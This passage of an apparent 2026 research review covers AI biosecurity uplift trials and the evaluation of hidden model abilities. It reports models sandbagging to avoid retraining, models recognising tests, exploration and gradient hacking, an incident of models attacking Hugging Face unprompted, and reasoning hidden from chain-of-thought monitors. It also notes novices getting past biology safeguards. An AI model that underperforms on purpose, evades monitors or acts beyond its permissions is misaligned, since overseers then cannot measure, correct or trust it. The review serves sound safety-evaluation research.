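*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. In this study, 57 novices worked at a computer on biology problems from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design tasks that allowed up to 13 hours. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87).

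Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The models alone often scored higher still. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with models 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently did not get the models to perform as well as they could. Of the novices, 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

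The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants without a scientific background did the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. The other 47 could program, and usually did one long task each, either with or without AI. For one of the long tasks, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper it was based on, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. Some answers to two of the public tests were online, and a few participants found the questions. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they don't obviously explain a fourfold difference.

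### How both results can be true

A model can make novices much better at answering questions without making them much more likely to finish an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice chooses the right method for an experiment 20 per cent of the time with the internet and 80 per cent of the time with a model. On a test that accepts one answer, the model makes her four times as accurate.

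In a laboratory she can try again. After ten independent attempts, she has an 89 per cent chance of having found the right method without the model and almost 100 per cent with it. If she then has a 7 per cent chance of carrying it out successfully, her overall chance is about 6 per cent without the model and 7 per cent with it. The fourfold advantage has almost disappeared, and a trial of 153 people would have practically no chance of detecting the remaining difference.

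In this example, the model matters little because the novice has plenty of time and materials. An attacker with only one or two attempts would gain much more from choosing correctly the first time. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts, so the trial may have understated how useful a model would be to someone working under pressure.

Wrong advice may also explain part of the gap. Hong and colleagues found that the models could explain routine procedures well but often gave incorrect answers about assembling DNA, which depended on details of the experiment. People with models requested their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups named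 YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to hold an instrument.

A better chatbot could have changed the trial's result if bad advice was the main obstacle, but might not have changed it much if the main obstacle was practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this question in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, confirmed that the models often gave wrong advice, and found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This makes it risky to apply the trial's result to newer models, although novices may still struggle to carry out better advice in the lab.

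Other evidence suggests that practical skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without one. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is expert opinion, based on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience rather than a new experiment. Machines may also take over some of the handwork. In validation experiments for *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly.

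*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but it could test this only on the task of growing cells, and only among people with very little experience.

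### A weak case for wider action

When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it had the results of the laboratory trial but still could not say whether its models had passed the threshold. Its quick tests could not settle the question either way, and the trial had not settled it. When the paper appeared that month, Claude Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic had more capable models.

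Anthropic originally planned to adopt safeguards if a model reached one of its thresholds, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It adopted the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with what it called "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

A company can choose on its own to pay for a safeguard that may prove unnecessary. Competitors and legislators who are asked to share the cost will want to know how likely the danger is. They can't learn this from a statement that Anthropic could not rule it out, which would be equally true if the probability were 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Opponents can also cite a trial in which slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, and they may not mention how little a trial of that size can exclude.

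Besides the ambiguous evidence, Anthropic blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation, and said that some of its strictest planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The conservative assumption had not worked as an argument to outsiders, but it had worked as an internal rule. Anthropic credited the thresholds with pushing it to develop better classifiers at a reasonable cost, and noted that other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

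In response, version 3.0 of the policy separated the safeguards that Anthropic would adopt regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced risk reports, which cover a model's abilities, how people might misuse them and the safeguards together. Anthropic said it would publish these reports every three to six months and have outside experts review them in some circumstances. In such a report, a developer can give its best estimate of a risk even when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

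### From novices to experts

Anthropic now calls its lower biological and chemical threshold CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and its higher one CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model Anthropic evaluated under the revised policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that evaluation, the model had probably crossed CB-1, and it scored so well on many of the tests that Anthropic had to rely partly on judgment.

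In July 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and kept the same level of protection as for its predecessor. The company had earlier said that it could not rule out that its models had passed the lower threshold. It now treated them as having passed it, though no laboratory trial had shown that they had. Better quick-test results and expert judgment had made the conservative assumption more plausible, and Anthropic had little reason to spend months trying to disprove it for models it would soon replace.

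The uncertainty then moved to the higher threshold. In 2025 Anthropic was confident that Claude Opus 4 was far below the level at which a model could substantially help well-equipped teams. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this much less clear than its earlier judgments. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The laboratory trial is of little use here, because experts who can already do the experiments need different help from novices.

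Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the two products as the same model with different levels of protection. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biologist who has only Fable therefore can't get its help with those biology tasks, however much or little the model could really help an attacker.

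### Tests of 2026 models

As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published results from a laboratory trial in which novices used models released that year. Developers have instead tried quicker methods. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, some with the company's new Beam model and some with Kimi K3, an existing model whose files are public. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. The plans made with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

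Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 instead of the internet, so it measured how much danger Beam's release would add to what was already available. This comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it can't show that Beam is safe. If Kimi K3 could already help a novice considerably, Beam could score lower and still be dangerous. And if every developer compared its model with the most capable one already released, each small increase might look acceptable while the total risk kept growing.

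OpenAI has been building tests that resemble laboratory work but need no novices. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and unclear images that published papers tend to omit. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another evaluation in which a model completed as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow using harmless organisms. Developers can repeat such tests for every new model, and the tests cover some of the troubleshooting that ordinary question tests miss. But they don't measure whether a novice would recognise a wrong answer or have the skill to act on a right one.

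Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the quick tests to predict what a human trial would find. Researchers would measure uplift in trials with several models, work out how it varies with the models' test scores, and use the relationship to estimate a new model's uplift. They would then need a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the estimate was worryingly high. For laboratory work, however, there is only one large trial, and its participants could switch between models, so it provides a single uncertain result for a mixture of models. The method also stops working when models reach the top of a test, because their scores no longer rise as they improve.

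Researchers would need several more laboratory trials, with models of different strengths, to make such predictions with any confidence. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but the trials are at an early stage.

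## Abilities a model may withhold: how far elicitation can set an upper bound

The participants in the laboratory trial were trying to succeed, so their failures were evidence of how hard the work was. Evaluators can't assume that a model is trying, because it may be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

A developer that wants to drop a safeguard because a model failed a test therefore needs a reason to believe that the test measured the model's full ability. Elicitation can sometimes provide that reason. To check how often it does, researchers have built models that hide abilities and then tried to recover those abilities.

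### Two ways to argue that a model did its best

According to Redwood Research's January 2025 essay on elicitation, a developer can argue either that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging or that training on similar tasks would expose and remove any sandbagging.

To argue that sandbagging is unlikely, the developer starts with a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. If that training included some dangerous tasks, it probably removed any general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would have shown up during training. But a model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most, and the training may not have included those.

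The developer needs separate evidence against this narrower kind of sandbagging. The developer could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Sandbagging would be difficult to hide in the scores, because low scores on a few tasks would stand out, and the developer's ordinary work to improve the model would probably train away sandbagging on many tasks.

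This evidence is weaker than it was. In January 2025, Redwood Research thought models could barely reason about deception in this way, but experiments from 2026 suggest they now can. Many abilities also improve too irregularly for a shortfall to be noticeable.

The developer can instead train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if a model that would hold back on the test also holds back during training, where the developer can correct it. Suppose there are ten tasks, one of them colluding with another model, and the developer randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model holds back only on collusion, there is a 50 per cent chance that collusion is in the test set, where training can't correct it directly. If it holds back on two tasks, the chance that both are in the test set is 22 per cent (5/10 × 4/9). With several hundred tasks,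 ten of them affected, the chance that all ten are in the test set would be about one in 1,000, but a developer may struggle to invent hundreds of different dangerous tasks.

Training must also penalise the model for holding back. If human graders can't recognise excellent work, a deliberately mediocre answer may earn the same reward as an excellent one. Redwood Research thinks this problem might become serious only when models are far more capable than people, since a grader can spend a week checking what a model produced in five minutes.

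Demonstrations have a different weakness, because people can only demonstrate methods they know. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Agents that learned to imitate the experts might do worse than agents left to their own methods. A model may also detect that someone else wrote the demonstrations, because it predicts each next word and can compare the text with its predictions. It could then imitate the demonstrations during training and perform below its ability when it writes its own answers. Developers could make this harder by replacing parts of the model's own answers with human text at irregular intervals.

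Even well-designed training can miss rare cases of a model holding back. If a model holds back on one task in 1,000, its average score hardly changes, so training has little to correct. This matters if being able to do any one of those 1,000 tasks would make the model dangerous.

### The assumption behind each method

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, set out what evaluators have to assume for each kind of evaluation to be trustworthy:

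| Method | Key assumption |
|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model is not trying to game the test |
| Reward the model for success at the task, then test it | The model does not avoid successful attempts during training |
| Train the model on examples drawn at random from the same set as the test, then test it | The model cannot interfere with how training changes it |
| Examine how the model works internally | Not yet known |

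Hubinger expects the simplest method to become unreliable as models improve. A model can game tests without being good at spotting them. It can assume that everything is a test until it sees evidence that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number so large that nobody has managed to factor it.

When evaluators can recognise success but can't demonstrate it, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts. This method can only reinforce what the model tries, so a model can withhold an ability by never making a successful attempt, which researchers call exploration hacking. Evaluators can try to prevent this by first training the model on weak human examples and then rewarding it for improving on them.

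When evaluators supply the examples, the model can't choose what it learns from. To resist, it would need "gradient hacking", or thinking in ways that influence how training changes it, for instance by committing to fail badly if training changed its goals. Hubinger considers this so difficult that evaluators can probably trust the method until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model can edit its own internal settings or store its commitments in a database. Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures, such as too few examples or examples that don't suit the model.

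Both training methods measure only what a model can do when someone trains it to, not whether it would choose to do the same thing unprompted, which depends on its goals.

### Models locked with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check how well elicitation works. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then measure the hidden ability with the password and see how much of it each elicitation method recovered without the password.

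On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, possibly because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds too, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password.

Poor demonstrations were less effective, and adding more of them didn't help. Models trained on a weaker model's answers often performed well below their level with the password. Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

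Using rewards without demonstrations, the researchers recovered most of the locked models' coding ability, where the models sometimes succeeded by chance. They recovered less in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

These models followed a simple rule that the researchers had added late in training, so they may have been unusually easy to unlock. In a toy task, small models that had learned the rule from the beginning took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. None of the models in these experiments actively resisted elicitation.

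### The auditing games

Evaluators of a real model don't know whether it is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI played to imitate this situation. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how many were. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more if the model was hiding something, and at 50 per cent or less if it was not.

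The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking at the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Its estimates were as follows:

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tests | 25 per cent | 96 per cent |
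| Oak | Hid hacking ability only | 93 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Maple | Harmless | 91 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Yew | Harmless | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

Before training, the blue team classified one model correctly and raised false alarms about all three harmless ones. It was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. After training, it classified two models correctly, but it still raised two false alarms and lost confidence in its correct judgment of Oak.

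Reading transcripts failed against Cedar because its mistakes looked just like those of the weaker model it imitated. It also made harmless models look suspicious, including some that the red team had given odd habits as distractions. An automated reader flagged Baobab as suspicious because its score on the science questions, 49.9 per cent, was so close to half. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original for comparison, but Yew appeared larger, so they expected it to do better and mistook its poor results for sandbagging. In an easier practice game, in which the harmless models had no such habits, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models with no false alarms.

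Prompting was no better, since unrelated prompts sometimes improved harmless models as much as sandbagging ones. Probes were more promising. A deception probe gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but Baobab's frequent double negatives also triggered it. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Training on a single correct example of the tested task recovered all the hidden ability in Cedar and Oak. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tests, and the researchers confirmed only after the game that it worked there. The same method also improved some harmless models, including Baobab, whose gain of 10 percentage points on the science questions helped keep it under suspicion.

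Training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking, whereas in the 2024 experiments, recovering a model's performance on one kind of problem often recovered it on others. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests recovered none of the hidden abilities. If a model hides one narrow ability, an evaluator would therefore need an example of that ability.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to decide whether a higher score came from a real improvement in ability or from the model no longer sandbagging. Detection is still useful for finding out whether developers have a wider problem with deceptive models.

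### When training teaches the ability

Training can also overstate what a model could already do. Oak scored 13 percentage points higher on the hacking tests when given its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one example. Some of the extra gain may have come from ability that a better prompt could have brought out, and some from ability the model gained in training.

Noughts and crosses shows more clearly how training teaches. A single example brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

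Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish eliciting an ability from supplying it by asking whether a "reasonable" prompt could bring it out. A prompt telling a model to act as a professional translator only brings out French that the model already knows, while one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies some of the ability. Training on examples can do either, and the final score doesn't show which it did.

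This can change whether a developer applies stronger safeguards. Suppose it applies them above a score of 50 per cent, and a model scores 25 while hiding 13 points, as Oak did. The model's true level is 38, so it doesn't need the safeguards. But if training adds 35 points, the model scores 60 and gets them anyway. The developer could correct for this by giving the same training to a model it trusts and subtracting that model's gain, but in the auditing games, gains varied so much between models and tests that the correction would have been unreliable.

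If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the score after training is the right one to use. Anyone who downloads the weights could train the model the same way, so it doesn't matter whether the model had the ability before training.

### Models that resist rewards

The password-locked models of 2024 did not resist attempts to elicit their hidden abilities. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that did. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to underperform whenever it detected signs of a safety test, then rewarded it for performing well.

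On coding problems, the model passed about 65 per cent of the checks normally and about 20 per cent when it treated the task as a safety test. A version strongly trained to underperform stayed near 20 per cent throughout reward training, while a weakly trained one improved to two or three times its starting level. On biology questions, the model's performance fell even though the researchers rewarded correct answers. When they instructed a model to underperform on another set of coding tasks, rather than training it to, rewards restored its performance within 100 steps. Reward training raised performance more readily on tasks that gave partial credit, because it could reinforce attempts that did slightly better than others.

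Training on good demonstrations again recovered the withheld abilities. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from 80 to 98 per cent after ten steps. On the coding problems, even the strongly trained version recovered fully after about 100 steps. The demonstrations for that version came from a smaller model, with the poor ones filtered out, so evaluators may be able to get demonstrations from a weaker model they trust.

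An outside model could also tell these models from ones that were simply weak by reading only their coding answers and the accompanying short justifications. This may not always work, since Cedar left no such signs in the auditing games. Jang and colleagues made their models reason openly about underperforming, and they expect stealthier models to be harder to catch. They also tested only one family of models and one method of reward training.

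They then tested whether leading models would avoid training without having learned to. In one experiment, 12 models took a virology test in a setting designed to give them a motive for underperforming, and could read files about their own situation. A grading model judged that the models deliberately underperformed to avoid being changed by training in 17.9 per cent of trials when the files revealed the least, and in 23.3 per cent when the files revealed the most. In a separate experiment, instructions that supplied both a motive and a strategy cut Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy by up to 58 percentage points.

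Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about this strategy but are not naturally inclined to use it. A rate of nearly 18 per cent is high for a behaviour that models have no inclination towards, even in a contrived setting. A developer in 2026 would find it harder to argue that its model cannot work out how to sandbag.

### How often models recognise a test

A model has to suspect that it is being tested before it can hold back selectively. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's measurements of this suspicion in two versions of Claude. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so an evaluator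 who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought that awareness was falling.

Figures for later models vary with the method:

- Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one test of its behaviour, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).
- Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, judging by its internal activity, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings.
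- Anthropic calls the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and says that the model doesn't always voice its awareness.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treats the number of mentions as a lower bound on how aware models are of being tested.

These results are hard to compare. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a model's rank at telling tests from ordinary conversations can depend on which other model wrote the conversations. The wording of the question also matters, since a prompt that gets good answers from one model can get only guesses from another. A low recognition rate may therefore itself be the result of poor elicitation.

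A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily sandbag, or deliberately underperform. To look for signs of sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticises this check for relying on Opus to reveal in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. Cedar shows that a model, at least when trained to, can hide an ability without revealing this in its reasoning.

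A small share of sandbagging models would be enough to spoil a good test. In the earlier calculation, a developer could drop a safeguard if the test's miss rate was below about 15 per cent. Suppose the test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models that do their best, and all of those that hide their ability. If a share h of dangerous models hide it, the miss rate is

h + 0.1 × (1 − h),

which stays below 15 per cent only if h is less than about 5.6 per cent, or one dangerous model in 18.

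Training helps by getting some sandbagging models to show their abilities. If a third of dangerous models might sandbag, training would have to work on at least 83 per cent of that third to keep the miss rate below 15 per cent. In the auditing game it worked on both sandbagging models, but from two successes out of two, evaluators can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the method works more than 22 per cent of the time. To establish a success rate of at least 83 per cent with the same confidence, they would need 17 successes out of 17, using models that hide their abilities in the way a real sandbagging model would.

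If a model only sometimes recognises that it is being tested, evaluators may still uncover an ability it is hiding by repeating the task. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task in 60 per cent of the attempts where it tries, but recognises the test in a random 45.5 per cent of attempts and fails those on purpose. It would still succeed about a third of the time, and would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the model recognises the same task every time, so evaluators could check whether recognition varies between attempts or only between tasks.

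### Lower bounds, upper bounds and fixed deployments

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper ones, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method. Their main example is Meta's hacking test, on which new scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 71 per cent on a single attempt, and allowing several attempts raised it to 100. They add that a model that lacks part of a dangerous skill when tested may later learn that part from information it encounters during a task.

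Evaluators can in principle assess misuse if they are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. This is plausible if the attackers are amateurs but less so if they work for a hostile government, and it is plausible only while the developer keeps the model's files secure.

For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart agree that training could expose sandbagging where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws. But they note that a model might find new kinds of flaws, for which people have no examples to train on.

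Redwood Research replies that evaluators need to bound only what a model will do in one particular deployment, not everything it could ever do. Suppose a company gives a model to 500 vetted employees, with a fixed set of tools and no way to train it. A red team with more skill, time and access than those employees can estimate the most the employees could get from it. The estimate no longer holds if the company adds tools or someone steals the model's files.

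This answers the objection better for known users than for the model itself. The red team can stand in for the employees because evaluators can compare the two groups' skills and resources, but evaluators have no similar way to know whether they have elicited everything the model could do on its own initiative. Redwood Research would use training to elicit those abilities, which requires good examples, and Barnett and Thiergart say these will sometimes be missing.

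### Which assumptions can go

For tasks with clear correct answers, evaluators can now relax the assumption that a failing model is hiding its ability if the model still fails after training on good examples from the same test. In the experiments, this training recovered the hidden ability and often added to it, so a failure afterwards is evidence of real inability. A developer can use the score after training as a cautious estimate of the model's ability without first deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term precaution, but warn that abilities may be harder to recover from models that hide them for their own reasons than from models that researchers have made to hide them.

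A success after training is less informative. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let users train it, the result may reflect an ability that no user could reach. The developer can't drop the cautious assumption on that evidence, but it also shouldn't claim that the model was dangerous before the training.

Evaluators should keep assuming that a model may be withholding abilities when they can train it only with rewards, since models can resist such training, and when their examples come from a different task. They also have to assume this for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer. Training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations may disrupt how it thinks and lower its score. For abilities such as evading a monitor, where people have no expertise to demonstrate, evaluators would do better with an upper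 bound that doesn't depend on the model's effort, such as one that follows from its architecture.

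## Reasoning that a model does not write down: a bound from its architecture

Developers check the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer for signs that it is about to misbehave, mostly with the help of other models. The conservative assumption is that this check is worthless, because a model could plan at any length in its internal calculations and write down nothing suspicious. A developer that accepts this assumption has to rely on other safeguards, such as limiting which tools the model can use.

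Giving up the check would be a loss. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who says that investigators had hardly any way to piece together what happened except by reading the models' chains of thought. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) of Redwood Research argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the most worrying plans, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company or behaving well in training to gain power later, seem to need many steps of reasoning in a row. If a model can't take that many steps without writing, it will have to write down some of its reasoning, and a monitor can read it.

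Asking a model won't settle whether it can reason without writing the reasoning down. A model that hid its planning would have the same reason to hide its ability to do so, and an honest model may not know how its internal calculations produced an answer. Researchers can give it problems and forbid it to write any working, but a low score might only mean that it was sandbagging. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind instead calculate from a model's design how much reasoning could fit between one readable point and the next.

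### Why hard problems go through the text

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers (probably about 100 in the largest models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*). It then turns the top layer's output into a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom.

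Information moves only upwards through the model's layers. A layer processing a later token can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A longer text therefore gives the model more information to work with without lengthening the chain of hidden steps. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token.

If a problem takes more consecutive steps than a model's stack of layers allows in one pass, the model has to write out intermediate steps as text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this chain of thought to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

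### Counting steps in a row

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from computer science called circuit depth rather than counting layers, because engineers don't agree on what a layer is, and one kind of layer may do much more computation than another.

Suppose a team has to add eight numbers, and each person can add only two at a time. Four people add the eight numbers in pairs, two people add the four results, and one person adds the last two. The team does seven additions in three rounds, and more people would not make it faster. A circuit is a calculation broken into simple operations like these, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

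Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
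- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by their weights at the same time (1), adds the four results (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies four inputs (1) and adds the results (2), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations altogether.

Opaque serial depth is the longest such path that does not pass through a readable point. If this network ran 100 times and wrote a readable word after each run, its opaque serial depth would still be 9. If it passed a hidden number to the next run instead, the depth would be 900.

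Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without a limit on size, any calculation would count as shallow, because a circuit could look up the answer in a table covering every input.) Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound, so any error overstates the depth, which is the cautious direction. The bound depends only on the network's design, so it holds whatever the model has learned and however it behaves.

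### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose files are public. They counted input and output tokens as readable. Each model's name includes its approximate size in billions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
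| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, because most of the extra parameters make the model wider. The length of the text affects the bound even less. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds just 8 steps. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490 steps.

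Each step in these figures is only a piece of arithmetic. Most layers of the smallest model take 169 steps, 77 of which are spent adding up long lists of numbers, at 11 steps per sum. The model has 4,490 steps but only 26 layers in which to do anything that might count as reasoning.

A model's design affects this bound far more than its size does. The table below compares four designs for a hypothetical model with 100 layers that processes 10,000 tokens, counting steps of roughly one layer each.

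| Design | Longest hidden chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | Number of layers | 100 |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from each token to the next | Layers plus tokens | 10,100 |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words | Layers times reasoning steps | 1,000,000 |
| Model that stores memories people can't read | No limit from layers and tokens alone | None |

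The figure for recurrent networks can be much too high. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has a mathematically equivalent form that calculates each new token from the earlier ones almost in parallel. Its real depth is therefore only moderately greater than a transformer's. They also consider looped transformers, which run the same information through their layers several times before writing a token. Looping the whole stack four times makes the model four times as deep.

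### How loose the bounds are

Sheffield and colleagues calculated a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure. They allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers to count as one step, so they can merge several steps into one, and they run some calculations side by side that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had put in sequence. For an ordinary transformer, they give the approximation

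depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds, but its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 per cent higher than those they worked out by hand. The program gave a low bound for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. However, in a later paper the same program gave a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Either the mixture-of-experts model is deeper or the program missed more shortcuts in it.

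A single figure therefore means little. Comparing two figures is more reliable if both come from the same method of calculation and the same effort to find shortcuts.

### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times

The calculation also depends on which points count as readable, and this choice can change the result far more than any shortcut. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that revises a whole block of text at once instead of writing from left to right. The block starts as random tokens, and the model revises it up to 48 times, until the text settles.

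After each revision, the model passes on its current draft and a vector for each position in the text. Each vector blends the candidate tokens for that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. People can read the draft, but they can't read the vectors directly.

If the vectors count as unreadable, all 48 revisions form one hidden chain, and the bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. If the revisions count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. The higher figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the figure by about two thirds.

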